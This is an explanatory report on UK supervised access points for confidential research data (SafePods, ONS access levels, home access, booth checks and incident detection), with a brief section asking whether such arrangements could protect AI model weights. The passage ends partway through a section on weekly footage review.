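# SafePods and other certified access points: local supervised access to confidential data, and whether it could work for AI model weights

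## Confidential data, safe rooms and home access

A certified access point is a booth, desk, room or device where a researcher can analyse confidential data under supervision, without travelling to the organisation that holds the data. The records normally stay on that organisation's computers, and the researcher works on them through a screen. An employee of the host, typically a university, checks the researcher in and out. The best-developed example in the UK is the SafePod Network, which since 2021 has opened small prefabricated rooms, most of them in universities. Access points are a middle option between a supervised room on the data holder's premises and a connection from the researcher's home.

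### Why removing names is not enough

Statistical offices publish totals and averages calculated from microdata, which are records with one row for each person, household or firm. A row in an education file might contain a pupil's school, exam results and ethnic group, and a linked file might add the same person's earnings ten years later. Some microdata come from surveys. Others are administrative records that government departments collect while running schools, courts and hospitals, and these cover millions of people who never volunteered for a study.

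Before any researcher sees such a file, the organisation preparing it removes names, addresses and identifying numbers. This is called de-identification. The file still can't safely go on the internet, because the remaining columns may identify someone. A month of birth, a district and the date of one operation may together match only one row, and anyone who knows those three things about a neighbour can find that row and read the rest of it.

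By 2026, researchers using UK Biobank, a study that holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, had repeatedly uploaded its de-identified files to a public code-sharing site by accident. One file held hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. The Guardian then identified a participant from two easily known facts. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Rocher and Morley say this confirmed earlier research showing that individual records are often unique in datasets with ordinary demographic and health attributes. They add that the UK's data protection regulator counts data as personal if someone could re-identify people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques, whatever label the holder gives it.

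UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, took a different view. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* told participants that in 14 years the organisation had found no evidence of anyone being unwillingly identified. Both statements can be true, because Collins was describing the harm found so far, while Rocher and Morley were describing what a motivated reader could do. Someone deciding whether to publish a file has to base the decision on what a reader could do, because nobody can recall the file once it is published.

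### The trusted research environment and the Five Safes

When data is too confidential to send to researchers, they can analyse it in a trusted research environment, a computer system that doesn't let them download the records. The organisation that runs the system is called a data service. Examples are the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the SAIL Databank in Wales. A data service often holds records on behalf of a data owner, usually a government department, which decides who may use them and from where.

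Researchers must be accredited before they can use confidential records, which means they have completed training and been approved to handle them. Staff of the data service then do an output check on each table, chart or set of estimates that a researcher wants to take away, and hold back anything that could expose an individual, such as a table cell with only two people in it.

Most data services describe these arrangements using the Five Safes framework. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a proposal that went to the ONS board in 2003 with four headings. The fifth, data, had been added by 2008. Under *projects*, the data owner decides whether the proposed use is lawful, ethical and of some benefit. *People* covers whether the researchers have the skills and training to handle the data and will probably follow the rules. *Settings*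 covers where the data are held, what physical and technical limits apply to the user, and whether anyone would notice a mistake. *Outputs* covers the risk that published results identify someone. *Data* covers whether the data have enough detail for the project and no more than it needs. According to *What is the Five Safes framework*, an explainer for researchers, the framework also helped shape the research provisions of the Digital Economy Act, the UK law that requires accreditation.

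Each of the five is a matter of degree, and a data owner can loosen one if they tighten another. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three ways of releasing the same dataset.

| Control on | Open data | Licensed download | Controlled use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some (online application) | High (application with human review) |
| People | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
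| Settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Outputs | None | None | High (manual review of every output) |
| Data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (for example, little geographical detail) | Minimal (de-identification only) |

With open data, the file itself has to provide all the protection, so it can contain little detail. Controlled use leaves the file almost intact, which is why researchers want it, but protection then depends almost entirely on the other four controls. The UK's statistics regulator, OSR, calls the Five Safes framework "a huge success story" in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*. Green and Ritchie are a little less enthusiastic. They point out that the framework is a way of thinking and prescribes no solution, and they mention a government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider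 meaningless.

UK Biobank also provides an example of controlled use without output checks. Until 2024, its approved researchers could download most de-identified data. From the middle of that year, nearly all of them had to work on its online platform, which restricted downloads of participants' records but let researchers export their results without anyone checking them. In April 2026, three offers of UK Biobank data appeared on a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) believes that in all three cases someone altered participants' records before exporting them from the platform, and that nobody bought any. In two of the cases, the hospital concerned said that the person responsible was not registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank closed the platform and decided to keep it closed until an output check was in place.

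The export and the borrowed account need different remedies. An output check deals with the export but not the borrowed account, because staff who review a table cannot tell who made it. UK Biobank's oversight committee expects the output check alone to prevent a repeat. It still matters who is at the screen, though, because that person can read data aloud, copy it by hand or photograph it. Nobody could remove half a million records that way, but one politician's medical history would take a few seconds. If data could leave only as files, it would hardly matter who was typing, and that would be most of the case against supervised rooms.

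### Safe room or home

A safe room is a supervised room that the data holder runs for visiting researchers. It gives a data owner more oversight than any other arrangement, because staff see who comes in and what they bring, and can watch what happens at the desk, in addition to whatever the computer system logs.

Researchers have to travel to use a safe room. Yu Aoki of the University of Aberdeen used three ONS datasets to study how immigrants' command of English affects their education and health. In SCADR's *Reflections from SafePod Network and HDR UK Scotland Webinar*, Aoki says that people in Aberdeen used to need the time and budget to reach London or Fareham, a town near the south coast of England more than 400 miles away. One trip is usually not enough, because the researcher may find a mistake in the code or a journal's referee may ask for another comparison. The time and expense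 may well lead a doctoral student in the north of Scotland to choose another topic, though a well-funded team in London will barely notice them.

Home access means connecting to the trusted research environment from the researcher's home, with nobody watching the room. The ONS allows it for some data under an agreement called Assured Organisational Connectivity. The researcher's employer signs up, and its researchers can then connect from its offices or, where the ONS approves, from home. Each session takes the researcher little extra effort, because there is no need to travel or book a slot. The preparation falls mainly on the employer, which has to meet the security requirements of each data service separately. UK Data Service's *The SafePod Network* (2022) describes that work as potentially costly and slow. Some researchers have no employer that meets these requirements, or need data whose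 owner doesn't permit home access.

With home access, the data owner can no longer see the room. The data service can still log the session and check the outputs, but it cannot tell whether the accredited researcher is at the keyboard, or whether someone else is reading over the researcher's shoulder with a phone in hand. How much that matters depends on the data and on how far the owner trusts its own accreditation. Data owners disagree about it, so the rules on where a researcher may open a dataset vary by dataset.

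### The SafePod Network

Before 2021, researchers had to travel to a supervised room to use data whose owners required one, and there were few such rooms. Lightfoot (2023) also complains, in *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK*, that each room gave access to the data of only one data service, so someone who used data from two services might need to visit two rooms in two cities. For example, until March 2024 researchers could open data from the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics only in the institute's own safe rooms (ADR UK, *Leeds Institute for Data Analytics data now available through the SafePod Network*, 2024).

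Chris Dibben, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, came up with the SafePod and developed it with Darren Lightfoot, a project manager at the University of St Andrews who now manages the network. Dibben directs both the network and the Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research (SCADR), which runs it. The Economic and Social Research Council, the UK's public funder of social science, funds the network through a programme called Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK). At the launch, Dibben said of the years when much of the country had no easy access, "This probably meant important research for public benefit did not happen." That is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to check because there is no record of studies that nobody started.

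A SafePod is a standard booth with a desk, a controlled door, a camera and a locked cupboard for the computer equipment. It usually stores no data and only provides a secure connection to the trusted research environment. A researcher with an approved project books a slot, and the data service approves the booking. A coordinator, who is a vetted and trained employee of the host, carries out the checks on the day. The same booth can serve several data services in turn. Because every booth follows the same rules, a data service needs to accredit the design only once, as SCADR's *SafePod Network* explains. Universities therefore avoid the separate negotiations that home or office access requires.

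For the user, a SafePod feels much like a safe room and has similar inconveniences. In *The SafePod Network*, Grogan (2022), a librarian at the University of Nottingham, asked Mike Adkins, an education researcher there who had used ONS data for almost a decade, about the booth. Adkins thought it replicated the ONS safe room, with the advantage of being on campus. The drawbacks were that he had to set aside a whole morning, afternoon or day within the working week, and that the booth holds only one person, or two if they share a project and a terminal.

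Published counts of the booths differ mostly because they refer to different dates. In August 2021, ADR UK's *UK-wide network of SafePods levels up access to data for research* (2021) named 13 places that already had one and promised 12 more. That total matches the 25 that SCADR's *Launching the SafePod Network* gives as the plan for the end of 2022. Some of the installed booths were not yet in use. Lightfoot (2022), in *The SafePod Network*, counted five in operation at the September launch and ten by the following March. By April 2022 there were 15, and the target for the end of the year had fallen to 24. The programme missed that deadline. In December 2023 Lightfoot announced the last of 23 booths, with bookings running at about 350 a quarter. ADR UK's *Our data services*, part of the programme's 2023–24 annual report, calls a later one at St Andrews the "24th and final".

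The figure of 25 was a plan, and 23 and 24 were each correct when published. The confusion has lasted because ADR UK's page *SafePod Network* gives a total of 24 above a list of 23 sites that leaves out St Andrews. Only 22 SafePods were bookable on 26 March 2026, according to SafePod Network's *Service status* (2026). The National Archives and the University of the Highlands and Islands were no longer listed, and Aston University was due to be added in May. Growth now comes mainly from the SafePoint, a custom-built secure desk that is cheaper than a SafePod and that an organisation puts in its own approved room. The first group, with four access points, opened in the library of the London School of Economics in January 2026, according to SafePod Network's *LSE SafePoint Hub launch!*. The network also has a portable version, the SafePack, which is a case of security equipment for offices and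 homes.

### Model weights

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, pose a similar problem. Outside researchers mostly use the leading developers' models through a chat window or a programming interface, which takes in text and returns text. That isn't enough for some research. To trace how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have to read the numbers inside it while it runs, and sometimes change them. The developers fear theft, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards.

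A data service can always remove the names from microdata and leave something worth studying, but a developer has no comparable way to make the weights of its best model harmless if lost and still give researchers the model they came to study. Under the Five Safes, nearly all the protection for weights must therefore come from the four headings other than safe data. How much of it a supervised booth could provide is an open question.

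## Deciding which data may be opened from where

In the ONS's Secure Research Service, a dataset's access level shows where its owner allows researchers to open it. ONS introduced four levels in a newsletter in November 2023. The two most permissive are available only if the researcher's employer has an Assured Organisational Connectivity (AOC) agreement.

| Level | Safe room | SafePod | AOC office | Home, under AOC |
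|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ONS currently treats a SafePoint the same as a SafePod and allows no connections from outside the UK at any level. A project takes the level of its most restricted dataset, so a researcher who works from home can lose that right by adding a more restricted dataset.

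### What changes from one level to the next

The data owner gives up very little by moving from Level 0 to Level 1. A coordinator replaces ONS staff, but the ONS holds SafePods to the same standards as its own safe rooms. This may be why Level 0 has almost disappeared. The current rules list only Levels 1 to 3 and let every accredited researcher with a project use SafePods. Level 0 is still an option in *Access Level*, a guidance page for people filling in entries in the ONS data catalogue.

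The step to Level 2 is bigger, because at a SafePod somebody from outside the project checks who goes in, whereas in an AOC office the ONS relies on the employer to make sure the right person is at the right desk. At Level 3 it also loses the protection of the employer's building, with its locked doors and colleagues who might notice a stranger. The ONS still monitors the service and checks outputs, whichever route the researcher takes.

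A data owner choosing a level is therefore judging how much a check at the door protects that dataset. The check does little to prevent theft of the whole file, but it helps more when a stranger could do harm by reading a few rows off the screen.

An owner could reason this way using the Five Safes, but it is harder to find out how owners actually reason. Felix Ritchie, who co-wrote the Five Safes article, reviewed practice across UK data services for the Economic and Social Research Council. In *Home and remote access* (2024), he reports that every service outside health accepted that the owner could veto a location. It was unclear whether the owner had to justify a restriction or the service had to argue for a looser one.

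### Datasets at Levels 2 and 3

One of the largest datasets that owners have placed at Level 2 is Longitudinal Education Outcomes, which links the school, college and university records of about 38 million learners in England to their later jobs, benefits and earnings. Researchers can open it in a safe room, a SafePod or an AOC office, but not at home (ONS SRS Metadata Catalogue, *Longitudinal Education Outcomes SRS Iteration 2.1 Standard Extract*, 2026). The same restriction applies to a survey of earnings joined to tax records for 1% of the population (ONS SRS Metadata Catalogue, *Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings linked to PAYE and Self-Assessment data*, 2024).

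At Level 3, a researcher can open the Ministry of Justice's assessments of offenders in England and Wales from home. The ONS SRS Metadata Catalogue's *MoJ Data First Offender Assessment dataset* (2024) describes records of how likely each person is to be reconvicted, their basic personality characteristics and, in one table, their risk of assaulting a partner. The ONS SRS Metadata Catalogue's *MoJ Data First cross-justice system linking dataset* (2024) explains that the ministry also permits home access to a file that lets researchers follow the same person through courts, prison and probation.

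Offenders' psychological assessments can be opened from home and the earnings survey cannot, though most people would probably expect the opposite. Who owns the data seems to explain more than how sensitive the subject is. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, is one of the controllers of both Level 2 datasets, and Ritchie found that in 2024 it still made researchers visit a physical room to use its own data service. Two datasets are weak evidence, however, and the catalogue entries give no reasons. The Ministry of Justice may also have tightened other controls to compensate for allowing access from home. Its entries specify restricted access, special rules on disclosure and approval of outputs, while the earnings entry has only the standard conditions of use. The Five Safes framework allows that trade-off, but the education dataset also has special disclosure rules and is still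 limited to Level 2.

The share of datasets at Level 1 matters most to anyone thinking of hosting a SafePod, because even a researcher with full AOC rights must either use a booth or travel to open Level 1 data. The ONS's quarterly figures give a total of 149 datasets in July 2026 but don't divide them by level. According to an undated ONS page, most datasets are available remotely and some can be opened only from an approved safe setting, so Level 1 is probably a minority, though its size is unknown.

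A reader could work out the share of datasets at Level 1 by going through the catalogue. The access level is an optional field, so counting levels might miss some datasets. But every entry must list the permitted access routes, according to the ONS SRS Metadata Catalogue's *Access Service*. A dataset that lists only safe rooms and SafePods is effectively at Level 1. A university would do well to work out this share for the subjects its researchers study before it pays for a SafePod.

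Outside the ONS scheme, some data owners state the access restriction in the dataset's title. The full title of the UK Data Service's primary school file *National Pupil Database, Key Stage 2, Tier 3, 2006-2016*, for example, ends in "Safe Room Access". The National Pupil Database also supplies records to Longitudinal Education Outcomes, which researchers can open from an AOC office. The two extracts may differ in detail, but pupil records evidently don't all have the same access restrictions.

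### What an organisation has to show for AOC

Levels 2 and 3 help only researchers whose employer has an AOC agreement. The ONS requires the employer to meet "physical, governance and technical security standards" but publishes little more detail about them. The practices of universities with agreements give some idea of what the standards involve.

The physical part concerns the room. In *ONS research data access*, the University of York offers to register secure rooms where accredited researchers may use ONS data. On governance, each researcher must sign a registration form before using the service, and the university approves the form. For home access, every data service in Ritchie's review also expected the employer to have an acceptable policy on home working, including guidance against opening confidential material in public places.

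The employer has to supply and maintain the computer. Most services also require the connection to run through the employer's encrypted virtual private network, and they accept office connections only from a list of known internet addresses. The ONS reviews each organisation's certification every year, according to O'Donnell's *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service (SRS)*.

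An employer with AOC doesn't automatically have permission for home access. If it does have permission, the researcher may connect only from the home address on the registration form. Researchers at the University of Dundee have to request a separate application form to be considered for home access, according to the university's *Secure access to data*. Those approved can connect at any hour, free of charge and without booking.

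The ONS cannot always check that researchers are following the address rule. If a researcher connects from home through a computer at the office, only the office's internet address is visible to the data service. A direct connection shows the researcher's own address, which helps to confirm that they are in the UK, but the service can't easily keep a list of permitted addresses. Ritchie suspects that organisations have made some of these choices without realising it. The rule also prevents an academic visiting another university from logging in there, however secure the connection. Ritchie expects researchers to ignore restrictions that seem excessive.

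Opinions differ on how hard an agreement is to get. The UK Data Service warned of cost and delay for employers that have to satisfy several data services in turn. Ritchie, writing about AOC alone, considers it a relatively small commitment and is surprised that it isn't almost universal. The early form was needlessly complicated for universities, but Ritchie now mainly blames their own internal problems and thinks better guidance could help.

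### From 4 agreements to 156

AOC was rare before the pandemic. O'Donnell, who worked on the service at the ONS, counted 4 organisations with an agreement in March 2020 and 81 by 2021, when about 200 projects were connecting remotely, many of them from home. Growth has since been steadier. ADR UK's *Data access points* reports 137 agreements for 2023–24, 19 more than the year before. ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* reports 156 for 2024–25 and an increase of 20, although the two totals differ by 19.

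London had 67 of the 156 organisations with AOC and accounted for 12 of the 19 added in the last year. The East Midlands had 3, Wales and Northern Ireland 4 each, and Scotland 10, one fewer than before. The counts include organisations of every kind and do not show how many researchers each one covers. Still, AOC has spread least in several of the places where an ONS safe room is hardest to reach. In those places, a SafePod may be the only practical option, even for Level 3 data.

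The ONS introduced home access at the start of the pandemic as a temporary measure for organisations with an AOC agreement. In a 2022 newsletter, the ONS told researchers that home access had "operated successfully for more than two years" and would become permanent wherever data owners agreed. In the same newsletter, it announced that its London safe room would close that September, leaving its rooms in Newport and Titchfield, near Fareham, and directed Londoners to two SafePods.

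Two years later, Ritchie still described the ONS arrangement as technically temporary, and the catalogue's guidance also calls it temporary. But Ritchie's interviews with data services date from 2022 and may have come before the announcement. The current ONS rules set no end date. The ONS made permanent only its own willingness to offer home access, and each dataset's owner can still refuse it. The Scottish government had already said it intended to return to safe rooms.

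### One researcher, two datasets

Suppose a criminologist wants to use the Level 3 offender assessments and a Level 1 dataset. The available access routes depend on the criminologist's employer and on whether the two datasets are in the same project.

| Employer's agreement | Project with the Level 3 dataset only | Project that includes the Level 1 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AOC with home access | Home, office, SafePod or safe room | SafePod or safe room |
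| AOC for offices only | Office, SafePod or safe room | SafePod or safe room |
| No AOC | SafePod or safe room | SafePod or safe room |

If the criminologist puts both datasets in one project, the Level 1 dataset's access rules apply to the whole project, and the employer's agreement makes no difference. Two separate projects would keep the offender assessments available from home. That works only if the study doesn't need to match records between the two files, since the ONS lets researchers match datasets within a project. A researcher who needs to match them could still do a preliminary study of the offender data from home, as a separate project, and use the booth for the combined analysis.

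The bottom row explains much of the demand for SafePods. A researcher whose employer has no AOC agreement must use a SafePod or travel to a safe room for every dataset, even those whose owners would allow access from home. Ritchie expected home access to reduce the use of SafePods substantially but had found no sign of this by 2024. Ritchie's explanation is that some data owners insist on a safe room and some organisations haven't set up a connection. If those organisations signed AOC agreements, most of their researchers would no longer need SafePods, but researchers whose data owners insist on a supervised room will need one for as long as that requirement lasts. Dundee and York each have both an AOC agreement and a SafePod, which makes sense if some of their researchers use Level 1 data.

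### How SecureLab and SAIL differ

SecureLab, the UK Data Service's trusted research environment, has no comparable set of tiers. The UK Data Service says most SecureLab researchers connect from their own workplace on a device it has approved. They can also use the service's safe room at the University of Essex, or a SafePod if the data controller has approved it. The service's *Access levels and conditions* also lists terminals abroad for a few collections, an option the ONS rules out entirely.

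SecureLab decides on home access project by project and person by person. *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data* (Ife and Clarke, 2025) explains that the service first confirms whether a project is eligible, and then each team member who wants to work from home submits a form. Some datasets also require technical checks on the researcher's computer and network. For data from owners other than the ONS, the UK Data Service (2021) required every owner in a project to agree to home access. One owner's refusal can therefore rule out home access for the whole project, just as one Level 1 dataset does at the ONS. An advantage of the ONS system is that researchers can look up the level before they apply.

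The SAIL Databank in Wales, by contrast, has offered remote access since it opened. Approved users log in through a virtual private network from their "preferred desktop computer", according to SAIL Databank's *Apply for SAIL Gateway User Access*. SAIL has also joined the SafePod Network, but a booth is mostly a convenience for its users who lack a suitable computer or a private place to work. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency, like HMRC, was stricter and in 2024 still required researchers to visit a secure room.

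These services hold broadly similar records about people, and much of what is in their rules comes from how each service began. SAIL was built for remote users, while the ONS started with access in physical rooms and added remote connections later.

### Whether any data still need a watched room

Ritchie argues that home access should be the default within the UK, and that a data owner who wants something stricter should have to justify it with evidence. None of the data services interviewed in 2022 criticised home working or had reported a risk to confidentiality from it. Home working let researchers work in short stretches and outside office hours, and made it easier for disabled people and those with little time to take part.

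Researchers working from home also asked for fewer outputs. They can look at results with colleagues by sharing a screen, which a SafePod doesn't allow, so they have less need to take out drafts for discussion. Staff therefore spend less time checking outputs, and fewer files leave the secure environment. Data owners seldom count this gain in confidentiality as a benefit of home access.

The evidence on risk is the weak point, because nobody watches researchers at home and the breaches that a supervised room is meant to prevent would rarely be noticed. Ritchie acknowledges that there is no evidence on how well researchers follow the rules about location. Screen sharing is a harder problem, because services had no formal policy on it and the expectation was that researchers would do it even if it were banned. Ritchie takes this as a sign of how useful screen sharing is, and adds that researchers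 protect the privilege because they don't want to lose it. A cautious owner could fairly reply that researchers who would break one inconvenient rule might break others.

The borrowed account at UK Biobank is a concrete example for that owner to consider. A coordinator who checks people in has a good chance of stopping someone from using another person's account. An AOC agreement also makes this harder, because the borrower would need the employer's laptop and connection, but a relative or flatmate could have access to both.

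This justifies a watched room for some data, but not the present pattern, in which the offender assessments can be opened from home and the earnings survey can't. If owners reserved stricter settings for the records that could do most harm if a stranger glimpsed them, those two would probably swap settings. Owners have little reason to reconsider, because they take the blame for a leak and get hardly any of the benefit when a study goes faster. A developer setting similar levels for model weights would have the same incentive.

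Ritchie's default is the better rule for most data, provided that an owner can meet the burden of proof without waiting for a breach. The owner should only have to describe what someone could learn from the screen, whom it would hurt and why the employer's controls wouldn't prevent it. Owners of some datasets could do this, particularly where a well-known person is easy to recognise. Keeping Level 1 for owners who can't also has a practical benefit. An owner with a veto could otherwise refuse to share the data at all, and researchers are better off travelling to a booth than having no access.

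## Running a supervised session and catching breaches

A data owner who requires a SafePod relies on a series of checks that starts days before the session and can end a week or more after it. Each check guards against a particular threat, such as a borrowed password or a hidden phone, and several work only if the researcher cooperates.

### Registration and booking

To use a SafePod, a researcher needs an approved project with a data service and must also join the SafePod network. Knight describes doing this at the University of York, soon after the network opened, in *Booking and using a SafePod*. Knight accepted the network's terms and took an online test of 24 true-or-false questions, and reports that anyone who has read the user agreement will get them all right. Such an easy test won't keep out a dishonest applicant, but a researcher who has passed it can't claim not to have known that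 phones are banned from the booth.

The researcher then chooses a booth and a time slot on the network's website. The form asks for the project's number and title, how many people will come and whether they want anything extra, such as the whiteboard or an additional device. An administrator at the data service receives the request. The administrator can confirm or reject it at their sole discretion and can set conditions for the session (Milne and Lightfoot, 2024, *SPN registration and bookings Governance Statement*). If the administrator confirms, the researcher and the coordinator both get an email with the details. The network told Knight to allow up to three days for confirmation, and it took five hours.

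The data service approves each booking, which gives it a chance to stop someone whose project has expired. The coordinator also knows from the approved booking whom to expect. A passport shows a name and a face but not whether the person is accredited, so without a booking to check it against, the coordinator would have no basis for letting anyone in.

Administrators log in to the booking website with a username and password, and someone who stole those might be able to approve a false booking. To reach the data, the intruder would still have to show identification at the host and then log in to the trusted research environment.

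### Arrival

At York, Knight reported to the reception desk in the university library. Under SafePod Network's *Booking Terms and Conditions*, researchers must bring an original passport or driving licence to be admitted. A coordinator can cancel the slot of a researcher who is more than 15 minutes late and hasn't been in touch. The coordinator also gives an induction on a first visit. Knight's induction covered the swipe card for the door, the locker, the door camera, the emergency buttons and the adjustable desk.

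Coordinators at the University of Nottingham work through a checklist each time a researcher arrives or leaves, according to Grogan, so the library has to plan its rotas around the bookings.

The identity check is the booth's main defence against unauthorised users. Someone with a borrowed password, as in the UK Biobank case, would also need to carry the account holder's passport and look like the photograph. But the check happens only once, at the start, so a researcher could go out for a break and give the swipe card to somebody else, and a coordinator at a reception desk might not notice.

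Phones, bags and papers go into a locker on the outside of the booth. The current terms let researchers take in a purse or wallet, keys and identification, though Knight left even the wallet outside. The locker is meant to prevent photographs and written notes. It works well against forgetfulness, since a researcher who has just put everything else away is likely to remember the phone. It does much less to stop somebody determined, because the booking terms don't mention a search and a slip of paper fits easily into a wallet.

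The network strongly recommends that researchers use a password made of three random words and bring a written reminder of their login details, which they should keep in the locker and not take into the booth. A researcher who comes every few months may well forget the password, and a failed login wastes the whole trip. But a written password is also what someone needs to borrow the account. The note is probably at greater risk on the journey than in the locker. That matters most if the same login also works outside the booth, and Knight used the usual SecureLab login for the session at York.

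### Inside the booth

A SafePod measures 2.66 by 3.33 metres. According to SafePod Network's *About A Safepod*, only a coordinator may enter the locked area that holds the computer equipment.

The door locks automatically behind the researcher. Visitors have to use an intercom, and the researcher sees them on video before deciding whether to let them in. The screen switches off when the door opens, so passers-by can't see the data. Knight noticed this on a toilet break and found that the screen came back on after the door closed.

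However, the door and the screen don't detect who is in the room. If a researcher let in a colleague who wasn't on the project, closed the door and carried on working, the screen would show the data to both of them. The lock that prevents interruptions would also give them privacy, so only the camera could reveal the breach.

The automatic screen has a practical drawback too. SafePods now have two monitors, and after the door opens, the second may stay dark until the researcher logs out completely and logs in again. The network warns that booths can get hot in summer and advises regular breaks, so a researcher may have to do this several times a day.

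### The computer and the connection

The researcher uses a computer provided in the locked area instead of bringing one. It is usually a thin client, a basic terminal that displays programs running somewhere else. The network has removed or blocked functions that an attacker could use. The terminal connects to the trusted research environment through an encrypted virtual private network. Knight clicked on the data service's logo, logged in and could start work.

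This arrangement guards against an infected personal computer, which could record what a researcher types or capture the screen. Unlike separate laptops, though, the booths share one system, so a serious flaw in it could affect all of them at once. Every visitor can also reach the keyboard and mouse, and someone could attach a small device to record the next researcher's input. A coordinator would have to spot the device between sessions.

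The data service is mainly responsible for preventing copying over the network, and the protection is the same wherever the researcher sits. In SecureLab, for example, users cannot copy and paste data out or print it locally. UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) adds that the service records all user activity and that two trained members of staff check each output. They release only final results, meaning those ready for publication or a formal presentation.

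A data service can also put its own thin client in the booth, or an encrypted computer or hard drive that contains the data. If the data is stored locally, a thief who broke into the locked area would get the encrypted records, rather than just a terminal as with a remote connection.

Users could still copy information from the screen. SecureLab's rules forbid this, but they allow a whiteboard in a SafePod if the network's procedures do. This is a sensible compromise because researchers often need to jot down a figure while comparing two tables. The figure stays on the whiteboard in the room until somebody wipes it off, though the researcher could still memorise it.

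At the end of the day Knight signed out, emptied the locker and returned the swipe card and the locker code to reception. The coordinator can use departure checks to confirm that the researcher has left and returned the card, but not to find out whether the researcher took a photograph earlier.

### What a booth adds to home access

The case for a SafePod depends on how much better it is than letting approved users work from home. The table compares the two, using SecureLab's rules for home working.

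| Threat | In a SafePod | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person at the keyboard | Coordinator checks identification once, at the start | Login, through the employer's approved connection |
| Companion or passer-by | Locked door, and a screen that switches off when it opens | Researcher must keep the screen out of other people's sight |
| Photograph | Phone in the locker, camera in the booth | Rule against copying from the screen |
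| Written notes | Papers in the locker, camera in the booth | Rule against copying from the screen |
| Infected computer | Network's hardened computer | Employer-managed computer with anti-malware software and automatic security updates |
| Copying over the network | Trusted research environment blocks it | Trusted research environment blocks it |

The difference is small for the last two threats. Security updates must be installed on the home computer within 14 days of release, and it may not run screen-capture or remote-control software, although a computer also used for email is harder to keep secure than a single-purpose terminal. A data owner who worries mainly about hackers or bulk copying gains little by sending researchers to a booth.

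The booth is clearly better at keeping out the wrong person and passers-by. Against photographs, notes, or a companion the researcher has let in, it is better only if the locker rule works or the camera catches people who break it. Once the door closes, the camera is the only one of these controls that can show what people are doing inside.

### Whether the camera always records

When the network was new, the camera did not always record. In February 2022 Grogan wrote that the data service decided whether CCTV was on for a booking. During Knight's session the camera was off and the telephone was no longer in the booth, both of which Knight had expected. SafePod Network's *SPN develops SafeSpace*, which announced a way to turn an ordinary room into a safe setting, also made use of the camera depend on the data service's requirements.

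More recent descriptions present the camera as a standard part of the service. SafePod Network's *Secure data access Services* lists a "CCTV camera with footage review" among its security measures. The University of Bath's *CCTV code of practice* (2025) says that the network operates the recording system inside the SafePod in the university's library. That system is separate from the university's own cameras, which number more than 700. The separation is useful because the host's security staff don't run the system that films their colleagues.

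None of these descriptions includes a commitment to record every session. Data services can still set conditions for each booking, and may still be able to have the camera turned off. Recording seems to be normal now, but a data owner who depends on it should make it a written condition of access and ask the data service to confirm that it applies to every booking.

### What the reviewers have caught

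The main evidence on rule-breaking comes from *Interim evaluation of Administrative Data Research UK* (Kendall, Martinescu and colleagues, 2024). Two consultancies, Oxford Insights and Lateral Economics, wrote it for UK Research and Innovation, the public body that includes the network's funder. They looked at the network's own records and interviewed people involved.

Researchers had broken rules for using the booth, for example by bringing in notes or using a mobile phone. Kendall and colleagues stress that these incidents were not leaks. Reviewers check the CCTV footage weekly and refer what they find to the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data. The controller decides what to do and usually suspends the researcher's account. This takes less than a week. Records began at the end of 2021, and the number of incidents per session was not rising.

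A steady ratio is mildly reassuring, because the network was opening new booths during that period and many of the users and coordinators must have been new. But the ratio includes only the incidents that reviewers noticed. Noticing 20 incidents in a year would mean there were 25 if reviewers caught four out of five, or 100 if they caught one in five. The ratio would look steady in either case, as long as reviewers caught the same share each year.

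Sessions without a camera make the ratio harder to interpret, because reviewers have no footage in which to spot a phone. If the total included sessions like Knight's, the true rate in the booths was higher than the recorded one. The network could measure how much its reviewers miss by asking a few trusted people to break the rules on purpose, without warning the reviewers, and counting how many of these breaches the reviewers catch. A data owner would learn more from even 30 such sessions than from several more years of incident counts.

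Some researchers probably break the rules for convenience, because they want their code and a description of the dataset's variables beside them while they work. The network was considering relaxing its rules on bringing these in, and Kendall and colleagues expect that to reduce the number of incidents. It probably would, but partly because some of what used to count as an incident would be allowed. Anyone comparing the figures before and after the change would need to exclude incidents involving code and variable descriptions.

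Kendall and colleagues also found no evidence of a personal data leak serious enough to report to the UK's data protection regulator. That finding covers the whole ADR UK programme, including researchers who never used a SafePod. It also doesn't rule out undetected leaks, such as a researcher photographing a neighbour's record and telling nobody.

Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether leaks are rare enough, since serious leaks are presumably rare and the number of sessions is modest. At the end of 2023 researchers were making about 350 bookings a quarter, or 1,400 a year. A year without a leak would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one leak in 470 sessions. For most datasets, the data owner would want a much lower rate.

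The evaluation also doesn't compare SafePods with home access. Nobody films researchers at home, so there are no weekly counts of phones and notes to compare with the SafePod figures. If the network records more infractions than an employer with an AOC agreement, the most likely reason is that the network looks for them. Neither arrangement has a bad record on actual leaks, since the data services that Ritchie interviewed had not reported a risk to confidentiality from home working either. The argument that SafePods are safer therefore rests on how the controls work, with little support from the incident figures.

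In the evaluation's survey, 87.5% of data owners, probably seven out of eight people, were very or extremely satisfied with the programme's data security. Their departments had already agreed to share data, so they were unlikely to be the most worried data owners. Their confidence still matters in practice, even if the evidence behind it is thin, because they decide where researchers may open the data.

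### What a weekly review can and cannot do

Suppose a researcher photographs the screen on a Monday. The reviewers might not see the footage until the following Monday, and the data controller might take most of another week to act. Suspension would then prevent more photographs in the booth, but the first would have been on the researcher's phone for up to two weeks, and anyone could have a copy.

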